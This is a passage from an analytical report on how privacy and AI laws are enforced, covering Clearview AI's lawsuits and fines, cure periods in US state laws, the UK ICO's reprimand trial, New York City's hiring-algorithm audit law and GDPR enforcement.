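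The private suits had an early effect. In May 2020 Clearview, facing claims under BIPA, told a federal court that it was cancelling the accounts of all customers outside government. The ACLU sued that month and settled two years later. The court order from that settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. The order also required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out of search results, and barred it from giving Illinois state and local police access to the database for five years.

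Clearview's lawyer said the settlement required no "material change in the company's business model". That was nearly true, because the company had already dropped its private customers under pressure from the lawsuits. But the settlement bars Clearview from going back to them. Department stores and banks that once used the system lost a way to identify people, which reduces risk. The settlement didn't stop Clearview from collecting faces, however. Its database held about three billion images in 2020, and the company now claims more than 60 billion, according to the privacy group noyb.

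A separate class action sought money, but Clearview had very little compared with what it might owe, since $1,000 for each of ten million Illinois residents would be $10 billion. Its investors and government contracts had also dried up during the litigation, according to a court memo quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. The lawyers therefore agreed on a payment worth 23 percent of the company, due if Clearview went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could demand 17 percent of its revenue over a limited period. In *Injury Equity*, Schaack (2025) calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a way to recover from companies that, in practice, can't pay a judgment.

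Under the deal, people who object to Clearview's business would make money only if that business did well. Clearview accepted no new limits on what it does, and none of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that the deal effectively made class members endorse the conduct they were suing over. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia also opposed it. They wanted an injunction or at least a nationwide opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

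A federal appeals court threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026 because the lawyers had agreed to give Illinois residents ten shares each and people in most other states one, with nobody representing the second group. Judge David Hamilton's opinion in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) found nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity or with the lack of an injunction, since Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily and a trial might have used up its assets before it paid anyone. More than six years after the first suits, the class has received nothing.

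### Clearview AI and the European fines

Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. France also ordered the company to make its data processing lawful within two months. When Clearview sent no proof that it had, the French regulator fined it another €5.2 million in May 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*.

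Clearview has paid none of these fines. An investigation by Solomon (2025) found that it also appears not to have deleted Europeans' data. Fortune (2024) reported that Clearview's chief executive at the time, commenting on the French fine, said the company had no customers or premises in France and was not subject to EU privacy law. A regulator can't easily collect a fine of any size from a company with no assets within its reach.

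Clearview obeys the Illinois order because it is an American company and an American court can punish it for contempt. An Illinois attorney general with the same order would have had the same power, while a French plaintiff would have struggled to enforce a French judgment as much as the French regulator did. The case therefore doesn't show that private suits work better than public fines. For AI developers that sell across borders, where the company has its assets and staff may matter more than who brings the case.

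Britain is the exception because Clearview chose to fight there. The UK's Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). The central question is whether UK law covers a foreign company that handles Britons' data for foreign police forces. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), Clearview argues that the deletion order could end its business, which would make the order a far greater threat than the fine.

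In Austria, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, an approach that does not depend on the company's assets. The managers could face prison if convicted, a threat that would matter most if they travel to Europe.

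## Cure periods in state privacy laws and in the AI laws modelled on them

Most companies that receive an official letter correct at least part of the problem, although Clearview AI ignored orders from several regulators. Many US state privacy laws rely on this tendency to make corrections and include a cure period of 30 or 60 days. Enforcers in California and Connecticut reported that most of the companies they wrote to made changes, but researchers who scanned websites in roughly the same years found widespread gaps in compliance. Colorado and Texas have since put cure periods into their AI laws.

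### How cure periods differ

A cure period is mandatory if the attorney general must offer it before suing, and discretionary if the attorney general can choose whether to offer it. Many legislatures made it mandatory only for the first year or two, while companies learned the new rules.

| Law | Time to cure | Who gets a guaranteed cure | When the guarantee ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California privacy | 30 days | Any violator | January 2023 |
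| Connecticut privacy | 60 days | Violators whose violation the attorney general thinks curable | End of 2024 |
| New Hampshire privacy | 60 days | As in Connecticut | End of 2025 |
| Minnesota privacy | 30 days | Any violator | End of January 2026 |
| Virginia privacy | 30 days | Any violator | Never |
| Colorado AI | 60 days | As in Connecticut, except knowing or repeat violators | January 2030 |
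| Texas AI | 60 days | Any violator | Never |

Under the New Hampshire General Court's *507-H:11 Notice; Enforcement* (2024), the state's attorney general has been able to decide since January 2026 whether to offer a company 60 days to cure a violation. The attorney general may consider the number of violations, the size of the company, the likelihood of injury to the public, and whether a human or technical error caused the problem. Minnesota's attorney general no longer has to send a warning before suing, according to the office's guidance for businesses, *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act*.

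### California's 30 days

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people tell a business to stop selling their personal information. Businesses that sold data had to put a link titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" on their home pages. The attorney general's office sent its first notices on 1 July 2020, the day enforcement began, according to IAPP's *Top 10 takeaways from the California AG's CCPA enforcement case examples*. The notices went to data brokers, marketing companies, media outlets, online retailers and businesses that handle children's information. A business that missed the 30-day deadline to fix a violation risked a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one.

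A year later Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75 percent of the notified businesses had come into compliance within the 30-day cure period (Regulatory Oversight, *California Attorney General Sees Great Progress with CCPA Enforcement*, 2021). The rest were still within that period or under investigation, so the rate among businesses whose time had run out was probably higher. His office also published 27 case summaries without company names. Hutnik and Schneider (2021) point out in *CCPA Update* that in every one the company cured the violation and paid nothing. But the office chose which cases to publish, so the summaries can't show how often companies failed to cure.

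Bonta also launched an online tool that helps consumers write to a business that lacks the link for opting out of data sales. His office said these letters might start the 30-day cure period, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California State Attorney General Provides Insight into Year One of CCPA Enforcement* (2021). The tool was an inexpensive way to find more businesses without the link, but consumers can't see whether a business stops selling data after someone clicks on it.

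The first public penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. California's attorney general alleged that Sephora had sold customers' data without telling them and had not fixed the problem within 30 days. The case came out of a sweep in which the attorney general's office wrote to more than 100 businesses, according to Byte Back (2022). Businesses lost the guaranteed cure period four months after the settlement. The law firm Dechert, in *It's a Wrap*, reads the amended law as still letting the attorney general offer businesses a chance to cure.

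In November 2025 the mobile game company Jam City agreed to pay $1.4 million over claims that it gave players no way to opt out of the sale of their data, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy & Identity Theft* page. Before California's cure period ended in 2023, the company could have avoided a penalty by fixing the same defect after receiving a letter. The case suggests that ending the cure period did not persuade every company to comply in advance.

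### Connecticut's 60 days

Connecticut's attorney general sent more than a dozen cure notices in the first six months after the state's privacy law took effect in July 2023, according to the office's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024). Ten concerned privacy policies that lacked required information, confused readers or had broken links for making requests. The office found these by reading companies' websites. The others went to a grocery store that used biometric software against shoplifters, a car brand, an anonymous messaging app for teenagers, and a cremation company that had sent an advertisement to someone who had just finished chemotherapy. In all four cases, journalists, campaigners or consumers had raised the problem first.

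Connecticut legislators asked the Attorney General's office how many violations companies had cured. The office answered that it was difficult to say "with certainty". Many companies had acted quickly, but every case needed follow-up, and some fixes were incomplete. By the end of 2024 the office had sent dozens of notices, including more than two dozen in three sweeps of privacy policies. Nearly all the companies notified in those sweeps had taken steps to comply, according to the Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). Taking steps to comply falls short of curing a violation, but it is closer to what an enforcer can observe from outside.

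Many of the fixes changed only documents. The car company clarified which data it collected from customers and which from employees. The cremation company disclosed that it bought data from marketing firms. A few went further. A telehealth company changed how it asked patients for consent and assessed the risks of its data use. The analytics firm behind the cremation advertisement promised to stop using sensitive data about Connecticut residents in marketing campaigns. The office had sent that firm an inquiry letter, which contains questions but no cure deadline.

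According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025*, the ticket seller TicketNetwork received a notice in November 2023 about a barely readable privacy policy with tools that didn't work. It fixed the problems in December 2024, about 11 months after the deadline, and paid $85,000 in the office's first settlement under the law. That is a small amount for a large company to pay for a year's delay.

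The office relied less on violation notices when enforcing the rules that protect minors. It sent only two in the first year and mostly asked companies for information, because many of the problems were complex, not visible on the surface and "not easily 'fixed'". A company can rewrite a policy quickly, but it may need months to redesign an app that keeps children online, and the redesign won't give back the time they have already lost.

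Late notice of a data breach is another violation that nobody can undo. It falls under a separate Connecticut law, which gives companies 60 days to tell the people affected. The office sent 63 warning letters about delays in 2025, but it demanded money in the worst cases. Omni Healthcare took more than 14 months to report a ransomware attack in which Social Security numbers were stolen. The attack affected 330 residents, and the company paid $105,000, about $318 per resident.

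These cases needed different levels of technical capacity. A lawyer with a browser can check a privacy policy, but the office had to test an app on Apple and Android phones to see which data it sent to advertisers. The legislature had funded two more lawyers, for a total of six, and a technologist, but the office struggled to fill the technologist's post under the state's job classifications.

### What independent scans found

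The best comparison with California's cure rate comes from Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*. They checked 1,016 websites twice a month from January to July 2023, just after the guaranteed cure ended. By the end, 349 of the 496 sites the law probably covered, or 70 percent, had an opt-out link. Fewer than 30 percent of the covered sites without a link said they did not sell personal information, which might have excused them. Of all the sites with a link, more than 40 percent got its wording, position or icon wrong. Some of those defects are trivial, and the required wording had just changed, but the law had been in force for three years and a missing link is about the easiest violation to fix.

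A company that cures a violation by adding a small opt-out link at the bottom of a long page has complied, at least in California, but this may do little to change who gets its users' data. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan, 2023) cites earlier research in which 1.4 percent of users opted out when the link was at the bottom of the page, compared with 12.2 percent when there was a visible banner. It also describes a Consumer Reports study in which volunteers tried to opt out of data sales at 216 registered data brokers. About 11 percent of the brokers had no opt-out link on their home page, and 14 percent of attempts failed.

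Compliance seems to have been worse where users could not see the violation. The Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that automatically sends each website a signal not to sell the user's data. California's attorney general had ruled that businesses must obey the signal, but an ordinary user can't easily tell whether a site does. In 2022, while the cure was still guaranteed, Zimmeck and colleagues tested 464 sites and found that only 12 percent obeyed it. Some of those sites may not have been subject to the law, so 12 percent isn't a compliance rate, but it is far below the share of sites with links.

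### Why a high cure rate says little about other companies

Suppose 4,000 companies violate a law. The attorney general writes to 100 of them, and 90 fix the problem. The cure rate is 90 percent, but the number of violators has fallen only from 4,000 to 3,910, or by about 2 percent.

Companies that receive letters also have a much stronger reason to act than those that don't, because they know that the attorney general is watching them and that a penalty will follow if they do nothing. Other companies can still wait for a letter. Enforcers may also choose violations that are easy to spot and prove, and these tend to be easy to fix.

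Letters can still influence companies that don't receive them. California's case summaries showed other businesses what to correct. The number of summaries had grown to 40 by August 2022, according to Ankura's *2022 Update* (2022). Tran and colleagues found more links as 2023 went on. But after three sweeps and extensive public guidance, Connecticut's attorney general was still finding privacy policies that companies had not updated for years.

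### Did companies comply more once the cure ended?

Charatan's study comes closest to a before-and-after test. It tracked 25,000 popular websites every month from November 2022 to November 2023, starting shortly before California's guaranteed cure period ended. More sites respected browser opt-out signals by the end, which fits the idea that companies comply earlier when they are no longer guaranteed a warning before a penalty. But 24 percent of the sites that had offered an opt-out link no longer offered any way to opt out.

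Neither change can be credited to the end of the cure period. On the same day, California raised the law's main size threshold from 50,000 consumers to 100,000, which probably explains many of the disappearing links. It also let businesses drop the link if they obeyed browser signals, which gave them a new reason to obey the signals. Sephora had paid its penalty a few months earlier, partly for ignoring those signals. The study also included many sites that the law never covered, because it was designed to record what Californians see online, not to measure compliance.

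Connecticut has the same difficulty, since its duty to obey browser signals began on 1 January 2025, the day after the guaranteed cure period ended. New Hampshire and Minnesota may offer a better test, because New Hampshire's guarantee expired at the end of 2025 and Minnesota's in early 2026. A researcher could scan the same companies before and after those dates and compare them with companies in Virginia, where the right to cure is permanent. But a national company often uses one website for every state. Of the 581 sites in Tran and colleagues' sample that showed an opt-out link in at least one of five states, most showed it in all five, including Illinois, which had no comparable law. A change in one state's rules could therefore alter what users see in other states, and the comparison would understate its effect.

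Regulators may still send warning letters after a guaranteed cure period ends. In August 2025, Connecticut joined California and Colorado in writing to businesses that appeared to ignore browser signals and asking them to comply immediately, though these businesses had no guarantee of a warning.

### A British trial of reprimands instead of fines

From June 2022 to June 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, mostly stopped fining public bodies. It published reprimands instead and kept fines for the worst cases. It reasoned that a fine on a hospital or council comes out of the budget for services, which harms the victims of a data breach a second time.

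The ICO issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, up from 39 in the two years before, according to its *Post-implementation review* (2024). The review estimates that fines came to £1.2 million instead of £23.2 million, counting a few cases the ICO concluded just after the trial. The largest single reduction was for the Department for Education, which received a reprimand instead of a proposed £10 million fine after an outside company used a database of students' records for commercial purposes.

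In central government the results were fairly good. Nearly half of the 22 data protection officers who answered a survey said that their departments had improved or introduced procedures because of the new approach. After the welfare department received a reprimand for failing to black out personal information, seven of ten departments that responded to a follow-up survey had changed their own procedures. Several officers said that public embarrassment worried their managers more than a fine.

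Councils, police forces and health bodies were less positive. Some of their data protection officers said managers now took data protection less seriously, and that it had become harder to argue for staff and money. One officer avoided publicising the new policy internally so that colleagues would keep believing they could be fined.

Both groups faced smaller fines, but the ICO gave most of its extra attention to central government, meeting senior managers regularly and asking departments what they had learned from each reprimand. The difference suggests that warnings worked when the regulator followed them up but weakened the incentive to comply when it did not. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the samples were small, the officers were judging their own organisations, and the ICO evaluated its own policy, although through a team that had not designed it. The review could not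 link any trend in complaints or breaches to the trial. Some reprimanded bodies also said they had fixed the problem as soon as they discovered it, before the reprimand arrived.

A reprimand is public, whereas California and Connecticut did not name most recipients of cure notices. It also ends the matter, while a cure notice carries the threat of a lawsuit. A government department has no profits to gain from a violation, so embarrassment alone would probably have less effect on an AI developer that earns money from a risky product. The ICO has since decided to continue the approach, which still applies only to public bodies.

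### The cure in Colorado's and Texas's AI laws

Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect in January 2027 and mostly creates duties to inform people (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Developers must give their business customers technical documents about a system's intended uses, training data and limitations. A business that uses such a system to help decide on loans, jobs or housing must tell people it is doing so, explain the system's role within 30 days of a decision against them, and let them ask for corrections and a human review.

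Most violations of these duties are at least partly curable, so a 60-day cure period suits them fairly well. The exceptions for knowing and repeated violations are sensible, but the clause does not define "repeatedly". If a lender fails to notify 5,000 applicants, a court could count that as one violation or 5,000. Under the second reading, almost any sizable business would lose the guaranteed cure.

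Colorado's law also preserves existing rights under anti-discrimination law, and complying with it is no defence to a discrimination claim, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can therefore sue without waiting for a cure period to end. If a violation is discovered during an enforcement action, a court may treat a cure within 60 days of written notice as a reason to reduce the penalty.

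Texas guarantees companies a chance to cure much more serious violations. Its AI act mainly bans harmful uses, such as developing or deploying a system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The usual argument for a cure period, that a company may have made an honest mistake, is weak when the violation requires intent. Unlike Colorado, Texas extends the guarantee to knowing violators.

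If a court finds that a violation can't be cured, the 60-day cure period should only delay the lawsuit. Criminal law also already covers some of the banned conduct. But much of the cure period's effect depends on what counts as a cure. The attorney general's office has to read the developer's written statement and judge whether the new version of the system behaves differently. If the office can't test the system, the developer may be able to end the case with a convincing statement.

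| Violation | What the company can fix in 60 days | What it cannot undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No notice that software helps decide loan applications | Add the notice | Earlier applicants did not know |
| No explanation after a rejection | Send it late | The applicant may have lost the home or job |
| No technical documents for business customers | Supply them | Decisions that customers made without them |
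| A chatbot designed to encourage self-harm | Withdraw or redesign it | Injuries and deaths |
| Public release of a model that helps people build weapons | Take down the file | Copies that others have downloaded |

Neither state's cure clause is aimed at the last case. That case is closer to those covered by the frontier laws, which sensibly offer no cure. The first three rows show that even a missing notice is only partly curable. A lender that adds the notice for future applicants but does nothing for the people it rejected last year has stopped the violation without repairing it. Legislators could require a company to contact the people already affected, and perhaps to reconsider their applications, before its violation counts as cured.

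### When a cure is worth offering

The best argument for cure periods is that new rules are often unclear. Connecticut's attorney general has questioned whether an opt-out link at the bottom of a page, where most companies put it, is conspicuous enough. The office also urges companies to do more than "the bare minimum", and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the office wants cookie banners to offer equal choices even though the law doesn't require a banner. A company could read the statute carefully and still receive a notice. Colorado's businesses may have the same problem, since the state's attorney general has until the day the duties begin to finish the rules on explaining decisions.

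Small companies have a stronger case for a warning because they are less likely to have a privacy lawyer. In July 2026 Connecticut extended its law to businesses that handle the data of more than 35,000 residents, down from 100,000, and to businesses of any size that sell personal data. These newly covered businesses are not guaranteed a chance to cure violations, although they would probably benefit most from one.

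A third reason to send letters is that regulators have few staff. Connecticut's six privacy lawyers, who also review about 1,800 breach reports a year, could not have brought dozens of lawsuits in 2024. Colorado has even fewer staff for its AI law and will probably have to pursue very few cases or rely on letters.

These are good reasons for an attorney general to warn companies first, but the law doesn't have to guarantee them a chance to cure. New Hampshire made the cure period mandatory for the first year and discretionary afterwards, which lets the office forgive a small business that misread a new rule and sue a large one that ignored a clear rule. With discretion, companies can't predict who will get a second chance, and those with good lawyers may get more of them. A published list of factors like New Hampshire's reduces that problem. Colorado's guarantee lasts three years, which is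 longer than companies need to learn how to write a notice, and Texas's has no end date.

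## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to audit their hiring software for bias, but the city relies mainly on complaints from job applicants to identify employers that may be breaking the law. It received two complaints in the law's first two years. The city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, and state auditors later found at least 17 among the same companies.

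### What employers have to do

The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates and carries enough weight in the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

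Under the law, an employer whose audit shows bias can publish the result and keep using the software, although older laws against discrimination still apply. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the reasoning is that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then choose fairer ones.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer with one violation every day for a year would pay at most $547,500. The total could be higher if the city counted each applicant as a separate violation, but Wright and colleagues found the law unclear on that point. Applicants have no private right of action.

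The city's consumer and worker protection department was responsible for enforcing the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The department had received no new resources to acquire that expertise.

### What the impact ratio measures

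Every audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor divides each group's selection rate, the share of its members that the tool selects, by the highest selection rate of any group. If Company A's tool passes 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women to the interview stage, the ratio for women is 0.25 ÷ 0.50, or 0.5. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that the tool may have a disparate impact, meaning that it puts women at an unlawful disadvantage even if nobody intended it.

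Company A may never have to publish that figure, because the city lets employers combine their data for an audit if they use the same tool and each contributes its own data.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Other companies | 450 of 900 (50%) | 405 of 900 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Pooled audit | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 430 of 1,000 (43%) | 0.86 |

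With the pooled audit, Company A can publish a ratio of 0.86. The companies in the pool don't have to hire for the same kind of job.

The ratio also measures only how often each group passes, not whether the tool picks the right people. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.0, as would one that passed the strongest men and the weakest women at equal rates. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and it may leave out any group making up less than 2 percent of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, a fifth of the ratios were missing for that reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

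If an employer has too little data on its own applicants, the auditor may use test data, for which the city set no requirements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software to run the required tests for the audit firm Eticas, list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the law's difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

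### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined applicant could find employers' audit reports and notices. They trained 155 Cornell University students to spend up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed, which turned up two more reports.

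Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample consisted largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. It also included some employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, so the overall audit rate of 5 percent may be too high even for companies of this kind.

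The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a software score 40 percent of the weight, and experience and education 30 percent each. If the employer cuts the score to 30 percent and raises experience to 40, the law no longer applies, provided the score never overrules the other conclusions. This change doesn't alter the software, and applicants can't see it.

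Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

One employer said it complied by not using AI hiring tools for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere. A lawyer at Morrison Foerster had heard of others giving up AI screening, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Dropping the software means it makes fewer biased decisions, but some of his clients worried that their older methods, such as alumni networks and word of mouth, would reach fewer diverse candidates. Nobody has measured whether discrimination in hiring fell.

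### What the auditors saw

The published results look very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people in the audit industry told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, for the companion study *Auditing Work* (2024), that many tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that line. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

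An employer with a bad result has a good reason to hide it, because a published ratio of 0.5 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. If an employer that doesn't publish has a 1 percent chance of a full year's maximum penalty, an invented but plausible figure, the penalty averages $5,475, a risk most legal departments would accept.

The 16 people Groves and colleagues interviewed also said that data was hard to get from employers and software vendors. Most employers lease their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can examine a vendor's training data or how its model works. The law imposes no duties on vendors.

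The independence rules are fairly strict as written. An auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped build the tool, or hold a significant financial interest in either company. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate one. Companies being audited also choose and pay their auditors, as they will under Illinois's frontier AI law.

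### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The state auditors placed test complaints through 311, the city's general helpline, but three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

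The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department lacked technical capacity of its own. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that it had also skipped its own formal review procedure and had not consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. These lapses partly explain why the department found fewer problems.

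Both reviews covered only companies that had published something. An employer that ignored the law completely was not in the sample.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations and most callers could not reach it. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more help from the technology office, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate fully the violations that the state auditors had flagged. Wright and colleagues had written that the department has no power under the law to investigate proactively, but the state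 auditors concluded that it does.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech that autumn. It is unclear how much of this effort will go to Local Law 144. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, and a bill from May would create an AI oversight office in the department with its own complaint portal.

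### Why applicants did not complain

A portal would fix the misrouted calls, but applicants would still have little to report. The department asks them for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received, and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice usually doesn't know a tool was used, so the employers that ignore the law most thoroughly are the hardest to report.

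Bias is even harder to notice. Company A's tool rejected 75 women, but it also rejected 50 men. A rejected woman can't tell whether she would have passed as a man, and she can't compare her result with everyone else's. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, she can write to the employer and ask what type of data the tool collects and where it comes from. Those answers would not reveal whether the tool rejects women more often than men. Illinois workers, by contrast, knew when a time clock scanned their fingers, and the families suing OpenAI had their children's chat logs.

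Occasionally an applicant can run a comparison alone. After a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, rejected one applicant in 2020, the applicant tried again with a more recent birth date and got an interview. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023. The test worked because the alleged rule rejected every applicant past a fixed age. Two applications would provide almost no evidence of bias if a tool instead cut older applicants' chances from 50 to 25 percent.

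### Would a right to sue have helped?

Letting applicants sue for damages would probably have increased compliance with the law's audit and notice requirements. If every applicant who received no notice could claim $500, an employer with 10,000 applicants would risk $5 million. Lawyers would then have a reason to search job pages for violations, much as they looked for employers using fingerprint scanners in Illinois. They could also use discovery to find out how much weight an employer gave the software's score, which would settle whether the law applied. More employers would post audits, although others would lower the score's official weight to escape the law. Because the law permits biased tools, plaintiffs could at most force an employer to produce an audit and a notice, which might be compliance only on paper.

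Older discrimination law deals with the outcome itself. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after employers using its platform rejected all of his more than 100 applications (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025, *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*). Because all the applications went through Workday, he could argue that a common tool was responsible.

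His record raises suspicion but doesn't prove discrimination. If each application had a 10 percent chance of success, about one applicant in 38,000 would be rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance were 3 percent, as it might be for a popular job, about one in 21 would be. The rejections also don't show whether the cause was his age, his race or something else in his applications. He needs data on other applicants to show that, and he can get it only through the court.

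Unlike Local Law 144, the suit targets the developer. The judge held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, since they had plausibly handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim nationwide, treating Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). A developer that serves thousands of employers therefore has much more at stake than any one employer does under the city's law.

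But the case has moved slowly. In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. In June, more than three years after Mobley sued, the judge was still deciding which claims under California law could go ahead (People of Color in Tech, *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed*, 2026). Private suits like Mobley's matter more now because the Trump administration has turned against disparate-impact law. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal commission, criticises that change in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

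Allowing more private suits under the current Local Law 144 would also give employers more reason to hide bad audits. Wright and colleagues would make this harder by extending the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score, and by requiring every employer to file its audits in one public place. Connecticut has tried to change the incentive instead. From October 2027, its new AI law will require notices but no audits, and will let courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). This gives employers there a reason to test their software, although they can keep the results private until somebody sues.

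## European data protection and AI law

New York City waits for complaints about hiring software and gets almost none. Europe's data protection authorities have received hundreds of thousands of complaints, but only about 1.3 percent of their cases end in a fine, according to figures published in 2025 by the privacy group noyb. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, has far fewer companies to oversee. It gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and by early December it had sent developers questions but announced no formal case under the AI Act.

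### Enforcement of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Each member state has an independent authority that can order an organisation to change how it uses personal data and fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its European headquarters leads the case. For Meta, Google and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

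The hardest cases therefore accumulate at one authority, and authorities elsewhere can object to its draft decisions. On the day the law took effect, noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept targeted advertising. Ireland fined Meta €390 million over this in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. Meta then changed its legal justification for the ads from its contract with users to its own "legitimate interests". This was close to pure paper compliance, because the ads continued much as before. That November, after further rulings, Meta switched to consent and charged Europeans a monthly fee if they refused. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will generally give the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision, with extensions for complex cases.

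Collecting the fines takes even longer. By the end of 2025 the Irish authority had imposed about €4 billion in fines and collected roughly €20 million, or 0.5 percent. It cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and companies appeal the large ones. Some appeals succeed. In 2020 a German court cut a €9.55 million fine on the telecoms company 1&1 to €900,000, and an Austrian court cancelled an €18 million fine on the postal service on procedural grounds. Clearview AI has not paid what it was fined.

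The authorities also differ greatly in technical capacity. The browser company Brave found in 2020 that only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten technical specialists, and that half had budgets of €5 million or less. Brave markets its browser on privacy, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement, but the figures came from the authorities.

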